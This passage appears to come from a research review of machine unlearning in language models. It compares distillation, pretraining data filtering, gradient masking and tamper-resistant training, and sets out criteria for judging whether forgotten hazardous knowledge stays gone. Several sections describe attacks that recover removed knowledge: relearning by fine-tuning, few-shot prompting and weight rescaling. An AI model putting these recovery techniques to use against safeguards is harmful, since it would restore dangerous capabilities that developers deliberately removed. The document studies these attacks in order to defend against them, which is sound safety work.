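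The student can still copy whatever the teacher's outputs reveal. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left the teacher with 1.3 per cent accuracy on the forgotten operations and 80 per cent on the others. RMU left it with 6.8 and 62 per cent, and the student trained from the RMU teacher was less robust than the one trained from the MaxEnt teacher.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this method UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights $\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}}$ with random noise $N$:

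$$\theta_{\mathrm{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With both at 1, the student starts from random weights. With $\beta=0$, the formula only shrinks the weights, as in Stone and Jupp's weight decay. UNDO then trains the damaged student to imitate the unlearned model. This training restores the wanted abilities and moves the weights away from a scaled copy.

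Larger values of $\alpha$ made the forgetting more robust and the repair slower, while $\beta$ mattered much less. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped on Korean, but the benefit on arithmetic became clear only from about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. Part of the saving may come from Lee and colleagues stopping the repair once the student reached 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set. The method needs labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

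The results were weaker on WMDP, a realistic target. Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of Gemma 2 2B by a quarter, then repaired the model with 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training used. Relearning became slower, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods balanced robustness and general knowledge about as well. They attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which is plausible but untested. Their claim to match retraining therefore rests on small models with artificial tasks.

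One commenter on *distillation robustifies unlearning*, an online post about the work, found the UNDO results "underwhelming". The commenter guessed that better-aimed noise could achieve nearly the same robustness with 1 per cent of the original training compute, and also suggested using unlearning methods during the original training.

### Leaving the material out

A developer who has not yet trained the model can leave hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model list telltale terms from WMDP's biology papers. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was about 8 per cent of the main training data. The other filter used a small classifier in the final phase of training to keep harmless documents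 that the terms had flagged. Filtering took under 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and tests unrelated to biology showed no loss of ability.

They then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, while the best methods applied after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the method that redirects hidden states.

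Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology section, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer on its own.

The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so the computing power needed would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect data to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

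A model can also use facts it lacks if someone supplies them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. The filtered models' success with the abstract is not evidence that they already held the knowledge, since the prompt supplied it. Deep forgetting cannot protect against an attacker who already has the relevant papers, though such an attacker may gain little from the model because they can read the papers themselves.

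Filtering worked less well for harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering suits knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, while being rude or obliging requires no precise facts. This matches the results for RepSelect, which made biology knowledge hard to recover but did not do the same for the endorsement of cruelty.

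Teaching models false facts did not add to the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues took biology papers, rewrote them to be full of errors, and added them to the last phase of training. Some models then scored higher on the real questions, perhaps because the text had made them better at guessing.

Filtering may also work for models that do not process ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data selectively weakened models on tasks involving those proteins, and that larger models tended to lose more.

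Another recent proposal is to train a model that already has the knowledge to imitate one that lacks it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) does this with Zephyr-7B, using one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as the teacher. The student starts from its old weights, as in the experiment where the bilingual model matched the oracle but still relearned quickly. The paper tests the result by fine-tuning the student on school mathematics, a much milder attack than training it on biology.

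### Is the filtered model really harder to teach?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute what the filtering results mean. How fast a network learns depends partly on how its weights are scaled. Rescaling some of them can change the effect of each training step while leaving the outputs exactly the same, and it takes no data and almost no computation.

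Rosati and colleagues applied such rescalings to O'Brien and colleagues' published models and fine-tuned them on WMDP biology for 293 updates, repeating each run three times. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | On the attacker's training material | On held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
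| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model learned the attacker's material as well as the unfiltered one. When the unfiltered model's learning was slowed down, it did slightly worse on held-out questions than the filtered model, although nothing had been removed from it. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is absent. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no protection once scaling is accounted for.

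The results do not fully support that conclusion. On held-out questions, which are the better guide to what a model already knew, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though results varied by about five points between runs. The comparison also rescales only one of the two models. Since $T(M)$ refers to the best attack on each model, a fair value of $\rho$ requires the fastest version of both. The 293 updates are also few compared with the original attack's 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues limit their claim about these models to the runs and budget they tested.

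Their theoretical result is more general. They construct a model whose outputs contain no information about the right answers but which learns them in one step because it already has all the features it needs. This refutes the idea that removing information guarantees slow relearning, but not the definition of depth as relearning speed relative to a never-trained model, since a never-trained model with the same features might learn just as fast.

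### Filtering tokens and suppressing during training

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Removing whole documents discards useful text, since an article about greenhouse farming may mention disease in only one sentence. It can also miss medical phrases in documents about other subjects. In their method, a classifier marks the medical tokens. Training then ignores the model's predictions of those tokens and, in one version, also replaces the tokens with a blank.

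The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse on biology, but not on other subjects.

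Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with blanks needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of document filtering was far smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, perhaps because medicine appears in many more documents than the details of dangerous viruses, so an imperfect filter lets more of it through.

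Rathi and Radford's work also addresses the worry that a model without knowledge of a harmful subject cannot recognise harm. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. It could not reliably distinguish one medical field from another.

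Filtering leaves a model free to learn about medicine from whatever the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression, much as the reader of Lee and colleagues' post had suggested. They filter out the documents with the most medical content, amounting to 20 per cent of the training tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents they removed. They measure how many millions of tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, it takes to bring a model to the unfiltered model's loss on such papers:

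| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Even gradient ascent did little harm when used this way. At the largest size, the model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, though the suppression made it lose some biology knowledge. The effect on medicine also grew with size, while RMU added similarly little at 113 million and one billion parameters.

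If the filtered model stands in for one that never learned medicine, suppression gives a $\rho$ of about 20, so medicine is harder to teach to the suppressed model than to a model that lacks medical knowledge. This resistance is useful against an attacker, but it is not deeper forgetting, and a longer attack may wear it down. By the end of an attack that used 0.08 per cent as many tokens as the original training, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

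All the figures in the table are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, but the two tests are not comparable. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model the style of medical papers along with their content, and Glarou and Jaggi compare the result with an unfiltered model that was trained on web pages and had no such training in style. The 0.10 million tokens that undid filtering probably taught the model much more about the style of medical papers than about medicine.

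### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text, and a filter will always miss some of it in a large training set. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training on the text but controlling where the model stores what it learns. Developers mask the gradients so that chosen examples update only a chosen region of the network, then delete that region later.

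Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea as selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve some of the network's units for the material to be forgotten. Call their weights $\theta_{\mathrm{forget}}$ and all the others $\theta_{\mathrm{retain}}$. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as hazardous passes through the whole network, but its gradient for $\theta_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is set to zero, so it changes only $\theta_{\mathrm{forget}}$.
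- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with $\theta_{\mathrm{forget}}$ set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

When training ends, the developer permanently sets $\theta_{\mathrm{forget}}$ to zero. Masking handles unlabelled hazardous text better than filtering does. Such text still mostly changes the reserved weights, presumably because they already handle similar material. Shilov and colleagues tested this on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to forget. As they left more of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering soon stopped working, while masking lost its effect more slowly. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

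They also used masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the original loss, the same as after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The attacker needed 85 million tokens after a filter that removed only biology articles, and 13 million after RMU. Masking also gave a better balance than either filter between losing biology and keeping other knowledge, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent. Strict filtering was equally robust, so the reasons to prefer masking are this better balance and its tolerance of labelling errors.

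*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that have finished their original training. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Further training on hazardous text changes only a few designated experts, which the developer can then remove. Ordinary text trains the other experts, and according to the paper, this should make the hazardous knowledge they already hold decay. However, the attention layers and the parts that all tokens share stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in them will remain. This makes the method closer to ordinary unlearning than to gradient routing, and relearning attacks will be needed to test whether the forgetting lasts.

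### Training against the attacker

Some researchers accept that the developer has to work on a trained model and prepare it for the attack instead. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tamper-resistant safeguards, or TAR, in 2024. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker $A$ who fine-tunes a copy of the model, and then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

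Here $A(\theta)$ is the model after the attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is low if that model still lacks the hazardous ability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low if the model before the attack keeps its other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards trained with their method, TAR, survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of compute, and they cite two later evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less able. Training also runs the simulated attack many times, so each run must use little compute, and a model trained against short attacks may not withstand a long one.

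Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, replaces the simulated attack with a simpler worst case. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NPO leaves a model at a point where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. SAM looks for a flatter region. It can be written as

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

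where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is low when the model has forgotten. The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that does most to bring the knowledge back. The outer minimum then makes the model forget even after that change.

An attacker with enough data can move the weights further than $\epsilon$, which may be why SAM's results depend so much on the test. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the forgetting it produced weakened markedly as the attack grew to 500 steps. But when Xiao and colleagues added SAM to CIR, the combination protected WMDP's cybersecurity questions slightly better than their own method did, so flatness may help more when the edit is selective.

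*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also looks for flat regions, or plateaus, and tests its method on Zephyr-7B. After fine-tuning on 60 samples from WMDP's biology forget set, a model unlearned with NPO answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, about as many as Li and colleagues reported for the original Zephyr. With the new method added, the figure was 36 per cent, which is a large improvement, though fine-tuning on 60 samples is a very small attack.

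Layered Unlearning, which Qian and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed specifically to resist held-out recovery. It splits the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With two parts, A and B, the model first unlearns A while training keeps B intact, and then unlearns both. If an attacker later restores B, the model should return to something like the first stage, when it retained B but not A. In terms of the four-fact layer, the stages should give the two parts different errors, so that repairing one does not repair the other. The protection works in only one direction, because no stage trains the model to retain A without B. It also does not separate facts within the same part. O'Brien and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer can undo existing safeguards.

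### Did the two sides measure the same thing?

Sondej and colleagues say that Lee and colleagues have questioned whether unlearning after training can be robust, and they offer RepSelect's results as concrete evidence that it can, if the edit avoids the directions that an attacker easily reaches. They describe distillation into a fresh model as effective but suited to "a different regime", because it takes about as much compute as the original training. A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

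| Work | Model size (parameters) | Attack | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sondej and colleagues | 8 to 15.7 billion | 250 to 447 short examples, ten passes | The original model after the same attack |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million; 2 billion for WMDP | 500 steps on the forgotten language or arithmetic | A model trained without the material |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens, 10,000 steps | The unfiltered model |
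| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | As many tokens as recovery takes, up to 92 million | The unfiltered model |

Sondej and colleagues' attack was much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues'. Even at 30 tokens a sentence, ten passes over its 282 biology sentences come to fewer than 100,000 tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. RepSelect has not been tested against an attack close to that size. However, its models were harder to make ignorant of biology because they started out knowing more. Llama 3.1 8B scores in the sixties on WMDP biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent.

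The attacks also test for different things. Sondej and colleagues measure the recovery of separate, held-out facts. Lee and colleagues fine-tune on Korean and test on more Korean, which even the oracle can learn, so they compare how fast the models learn it. A method could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, RepSelect might prevent the recovery of individual facts and still leave a model that learns virology faster than one never trained on it.

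The sceptics also did not test the kind of edit that Sondej and colleagues defend. The bilingual model learned only to match another model's outputs, whereas RepSelect edits selected directions inside the weights. Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with SAM and other methods, and O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit Breakers, but neither group tried CIR or RepSelect. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the emphasis on selectivity. It argues that moving a model's weights further from the original does not by itself make forgetting robust, because random or harmful changes also increase the distance. It matters more whether the edit falls on weights that only the forgotten material needs.

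RepSelect's results are therefore good evidence against the broad claim that every edit to a trained model only hides knowledge. But no one has tested RepSelect and filtering against the same attack, so the results are not evidence that such an edit can work as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, partly so that others can study unlearning. Applying RepSelect to the unfiltered model, then fine-tuning it and a filtered model on the same papers, would be a much more direct comparison than any available now.

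## What a method must show to count as deep

A fair comparison between RepSelect and filtering would need a shared attack and some agreement on what counts as a good result. Researchers have used six main criteria. A method can meet any one of them in a test and still leave the knowledge easy to restore.

### Little held-out recovery

The first criterion is held-out recovery on independent facts. Corrected for guessing, Deeb and Roger's recovery rate becomes

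$$\frac{a_u-g}{a_o-g}$$

where $a_u$ and $a_o$ are the held-out accuracies of the unlearned and original models after the same attack, and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. A high value exposes a method that hides many facts in the same way.

The measure works only if the facts are independent. The formula gives a recovery of 58 per cent for the filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' runs, though its developers had tried to keep the material out entirely. Some of it may have slipped through the filter, but fine-tuning on biology also teaches the model new biology, and the formula can't separate this from recovered knowledge.

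The number of facts tested also matters. Deeb and Roger asked 157 questions in each of two runs and put the uncertainty in accuracy at up to 5.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives an uncertainty of up to 18 points for a single run on the about 29 held-out biology questions in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

Weight decay passes this test, although dividing the weights by a single number undoes it. Deeb and Roger note that a method might also pass by hiding each fact in a different layer. They also point out that the test does not apply to capabilities. The ability to write code, for example, is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

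### Relearning as slow as in a never-trained model

This criterion measures $\rho$, the relative effort of restoration. Since $\rho$ depends on the best attack on each of the two models, the tester has to try several learning rates on both, as Lee and colleagues did.

The comparison identifies models that only appear to have forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) took Llama 2 models that had unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned them on the forgotten answers. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the answers. Models unlearned with the paper's own method regained them more slowly, but still faster than the retrained model.

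A model that still holds the knowledge can also pass because it learns slowly. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who tried only a few settings might have concluded the knowledge was gone. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling of an unfiltered model has a similar effect.

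By definition, the true value of $\rho$ determines whether a method is deep. A measured value is only an estimate, and it can be too high or too low because the tester may miss the best attack on either model.

### Resistance to several attacks

Different attacks can expose different weaknesses. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after reducing the probability of unwanted answers. In tests by Sondej and colleagues, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's biology score from 0.495 to 0.132, but adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 0.510, close to the original model's 0.517 with the same examples. With NPO, another unlearning method, the examples raised the score from 0.139 to 0.511. Both methods would have looked effective if they had been tested only with questions and no examples.

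The tester should therefore report the most successful attack and not the average. Deeb and Roger express the goal as a contest between a developer, who chooses the unlearning method $U$, and an attacker, who chooses the attack $A$:

$$U^*=\arg\min_U\;\max_A\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of facts the attacker trains on, $V$ is the held-out set, and the average is over different ways of dividing the facts between them. In practice, the maximum covers only attacks that someone has thought of.

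That list should include attacks the developer did not prepare for. NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization is meant to resist relearning from benign text. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), fine-tuning on real-world facts outside the forget set still raised the unlearned model's score on the forgotten knowledge to 58 per cent. Sondej and colleagues found no benefit from the combination at their usual limit on disruption. After relearning, the correct answers had an average probability of 15.6 per cent, compared with 14.8 for NPO alone and 16.8 for the original model.

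*BLUR* (2025) reports that relearning brought answers closer to the original model's for all three methods it tested, even when the attacker's text had little to do with the subject. However, it measures closeness by shared words, so part of the apparent recovery may come from fluency alone.

An attack designed against a method should target the method's assumptions. Sondej and colleagues built both of their adaptive attacks on RepSelect's filter. In a stronger test, people with no stake in the method would look for other ways to cancel the edit.

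A password lock could withstand every attack on the list if fine-tuning failed to remove it, yet anyone with the password could still recover the knowledge with no effort. Resistance to attacks is therefore evidence of deep forgetting, but not proof.

### Paraphrases, other languages and close implications

A method can stop a model from answering one form of a question while leaving it able to answer others. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models on a dataset containing groups of similar examples, then made them unlearn one example and tested them on others in its group. In all but one case, the scores on these other examples fell between the scores before fine-tuning and the scores just before unlearning. In the exception, the model lost its basic ability to answer. The right target is the score before fine-tuning, because a model can often guess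 part of an answer it never learned.

Other languages are a harder test. According to Sondej and colleagues, the gradients for a fact in English overlap only weakly with those for its Russian or Portuguese translation, so a developer would have to unlearn it in each language separately. They predicted this from the gradients and did not test it by unlearning the fact and then asking about it in Portuguese. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared seven methods on TOFU with three multilingual models. Even with English used throughout, only one method, which was not NPO, met the benchmark's forgetting criterion while keeping the models nearly as useful as before.

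Wu and colleagues test implications with recall, which measures how many of the facts needed for a deduction the model has lost. Finding the best set of facts for this comparison can be computationally intractable, so they use a random search. It found 6 to 17 different sets for more than half of the facts. Because the search may miss the most favourable set, the reported recall can be too low but not too high.

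A model that answers with junk on a whole topic, in any language, would have excellent coverage and could still be shallow.

To count as deep, a method must make the model forget a fact across paraphrases and languages, because translating a question is easy. It doesn't have to stop the model from deducing the fact from other knowledge, since a model never trained on the fact could make the same deductions. A developer who wants the answer to be unavailable still needs to block those deductions.

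### Low disruption at a matched budget

A ruined model is hard to restore but useless, so testers must compare methods at the same limit on disruption. Sondej and colleagues measured disruption by the change in the model's predictions on WikiText, because it is less noisy than the loss on retain text and rises almost steadily during unlearning.

The result may depend on the limit and on the text. RepSelect stayed ahead on Llama and biology at every limit tested. At limits up to 0.03, the model scored between 0.687 and 0.704 on MMLU after RepSelect, compared with 0.713 before. Tests on general text can also miss damage to neighbouring subjects. In a separate check, the model continued ordinary biology web pages, and the share of words its continuations had in common with the real ones was 30.8 per cent after RepSelect, compared with 31.3 per cent before. This suggests that the model still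 writes fluently about biology, but it doesn't test whether what the model writes is correct.

An unmodified model has no disruption, so low disruption alone is not evidence of deep forgetting. This criterion is necessary only because the other measurements mean little without it.

### Knowledge from the original training

Tests should use facts that the model learned before the researchers modified it. Methods can look more effective than they are when tested on facts the researchers inserted, as happened with Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays. Sondej and colleagues leave out the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks for this reason.

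A test of deep forgetting should use facts the model learned in its original training, because a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology needs evidence about knowledge of that kind. But lowering scores on these facts doesn't show that a method is deep, since RMU lowers them and retraining then brings them back. A method could also deeply remove inserted facts, so depth doesn't depend on which kind of fact is removed.

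This condition conflicts with the use of a never-trained reference, which is easy to make only for inserted facts.

### Can any set of tests be enough?

No list of tests can prove that forgetting is deep, because a better attack may exist. Deeb and Roger's strictest definition shows how much a proof would require. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that year instead. If unlearning completely removed the date, the unlearned weights in the two cases would differ only by chance, and nobody could tell from them which year the model had learned.

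Researchers could test whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights by training the model on invented facts with randomly assigned answers, unlearning those facts, and challenging others to recover the answers from the weights. Correct guesses on most of the facts would prove that information remained, but failure would not prove that it was gone.

How a developer trained a model can provide stronger evidence. If the developer retrains a model without a random telephone number, the model can't contain that number, and no attack is needed to show this. This guarantee depends on the developer knowing what is in the training data, so an imperfect filter weakens it. For an edit to a trained model, held-out recovery on many independent facts is the most informative single test, but the other criteria are needed to rule out that the edit suppressed each fact separately, damaged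 the model, or left the facts accessible in untested languages.

### Depth at a given budget

Every one of these tests gives the attacker a limited budget. Let $S(M)$ be a model's score on the forgotten items, $S_0$ the score expected from guessing, and $M_o$ the original model. The recovery that an attacker can achieve with budget $b$ is

$$r_M(b)=\max_{A:\,\mathrm{cost}(A)\le b}\;\frac{S(A(M))-S_0}{S(M_o)-S_0}$$

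The attacker's budget can be measured in training examples or computation. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still choose the smaller attack. $T(M)$ is the budget at which the curve comes within the chosen margin of 1. A measured curve is a lower bound because it covers only the attacks somebody tried.

In an invented example, an attacker fine-tunes on $b$ forgotten facts, and the tester measures the recovery $r(b)$ of other, independent ones. Method P completely removes 70 per cent of the knowledge but hides the rest badly, so $r_P(b)=0.3\,(1-e^{-b/20})$. Method Q hides all of the knowledge well without removing any, so $r_Q(b)=1-e^{-b/500}$.

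| Facts the attacker trains on | Recovery with P | Recovery with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 4% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% |
| 178 | 30% | 30% |
| 500 | 30% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 86% |

A tester with 100 facts would choose Q, and one with 1,000 would choose P. The choice also depends on the margin, since recovering 15 per cent takes 14 facts with P and 81 with Q, while recovering half takes 347 facts with Q and is impossible with P. A single relearning score or time would not show these differences.

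Published results usually give one point on such a curve. Xu and colleagues allow the attacker only as much data as the forget set contains, so their claim that forgetting is irreversible applies only to attacks with that much data.

Examples and computation also need separate curves, since an attacker can spend more computation on the same examples without learning any new facts.

If the forgotten items are independent facts, the curve for a never-trained model stays near zero when the attacker trains on other facts. If the item is a whole subject or a tendency, that curve rises too, and depth depends on how closely the unlearned model's curve matches it.

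### Which model should be the reference?

A model retrained from scratch may not learn at the same speed as one that has merely forgotten. *UNO* (2025) compared the two using image generators rather than language models, with inconsistent results. It gave unlearned and retrained models the same 20 images and 50 training updates. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than the retrained model learned, but on celebrity faces every unlearned model regained more. A model can't forget more than all it knew about a class, so the digit result means only that those unlearned models had become slower to learn it. Each result comes from a single run.

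Tests of held-out recovery and benign relearning need no reference. When the attacker trains on the forgotten facts themselves, the unlearned model could serve as its own control. A tester would invent new facts of the same form as the forgotten ones, such as telephone numbers for people who don't exist, and fine-tune the model on both. If the model learned the forgotten numbers faster than the invented ones, some trace of the forgotten numbers must have survived. This test would work badly for facts that a model could assign a high probability to without having learned them.

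A developer who has the resources to train a reference model without the forget set must also choose the order of the remaining training, because modern models are trained in several stages.

### What the retrain-equivalence result rules out

Yu and colleagues call an unlearned model $\theta_u$ retrain equivalent if its predictions are close to those of a model $\theta_r$ trained from scratch without the forget set. They measure the distance on $m$ test inputs,

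$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2$$

and require it to be at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Their question is whether a "local" method, which uses only gradients from the forget set, can achieve this without knowing the order in which the model learned its material.

They study linear regression with more weights than examples. One model learns dataset A and then dataset B, and the other learns them in the opposite order. Each stage minimises

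$$\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{prev}}\rVert^2$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the inputs and answers of the current dataset, and $\theta_{\mathrm{prev}}$ is the result of the previous stage. The penalty $\mu$ keeps the new weights near the old ones, so the order leaves a trace. Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $X_U$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$.

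The right answers to those examples affect both models equally and cancel out of the difference between them. After $t$ steps, that difference is

$$\Delta\theta_t=\Big(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^t\Delta\theta_0$$

Under this formula, the difference cannot shrink in any direction, and it grows exponentially in the directions that the forget set uses. With a single forget example of length 1 and a step size of 0.05, the difference along that example's direction grows by 10 per cent at each step, so a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps.

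The theorem carries this over to predictions. After some number of steps $t_0$,

$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)},\theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_U^2\,\lVert P_U\Delta\theta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\gamma)^{2t}$$

where $P_U$ keeps only the directions that the forget set uses, $\sigma_U$ measures how much the test inputs use them, and $\gamma$ is a positive growth rate. Two models that are both within $\varepsilon$ of the same target can be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart. Once the right-hand side exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them has missed the target.

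The proof assumes the data come from continuous distributions, so the two orders almost certainly give different weights. It also assumes that no forget example is a combination of the others, and that there are at least as many test inputs as forget examples.

The instability of gradient ascent explains part of the result. In this setting, even a single model's errors on the forget set grow exponentially, so with enough steps the model would move away from any fixed target, regardless of its training history. More importantly, gradient ascent never brings the two sets of weights closer together, so stopping early does not remove the effect of order either.

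Comparing each model with a reference retrained in that model's own order would be fairer, but the theorem would still hold. The distance between the two references is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one model must eventually fail to match its reference.

For language models, Yu and colleagues rely on experiments. They fine-tuned five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal training first, second, third or last, then made the model unlearn it. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusal phrases by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. With NPO, the drops were 2.2 and 0.7. For some models, the loss of mathematical accuracy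 differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages. Two models could also give nearly identical predictions before unlearning and then diverge.

These experiments did not include a retrained model. Yu and colleagues infer from the large differences between the versions that at least one must miss the target. They also inserted all the material by fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, so the size of the effect for knowledge from the original training is unknown.

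The result rules out a general guarantee that gradient ascent, run for a fixed number of steps without regard to a model's history, will match retraining for every model. The experiments cast doubt on the same guarantee for NPO and its variant SimNPO. The result does not cover methods that use retain data, prepare for unlearning during training, or have certified guarantees under stronger assumptions. It also does not directly cover methods that adjust their strength to each model, as RepSelect does, because the theorem compares the two models after the same number of steps.

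The result also does not rule out deep forgetting, because retrain equivalence concerns a model's predictions, while depth concerns how hard it is to restore the lost knowledge. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched its reference almost perfectly and still relearned Korean quickly. Conversely, an unlearned model could answer differently from the reference and be just as slow to relearn. The result does mean that a reference should go through the same training stages in the same order as the model under test. Ideally, testers should train several references with different random seeds to see how much models that never saw the material differ from one another.

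### How five methods score

The table applies the six criteria to the evidence so far. "Distillation" means training a student from random weights to imitate an unlearned model. "Partial" means a method passed some tests and failed or skipped others. The last row records only whether the tests used knowledge from a model's original training.

| Criterion | RMU | NPO | RepSelect | Distillation | Data filtering |
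|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little held-out recovery | Fails | Fails | Partial: low for biology facts, high for cruelty | Untested | No clean test with independent facts |
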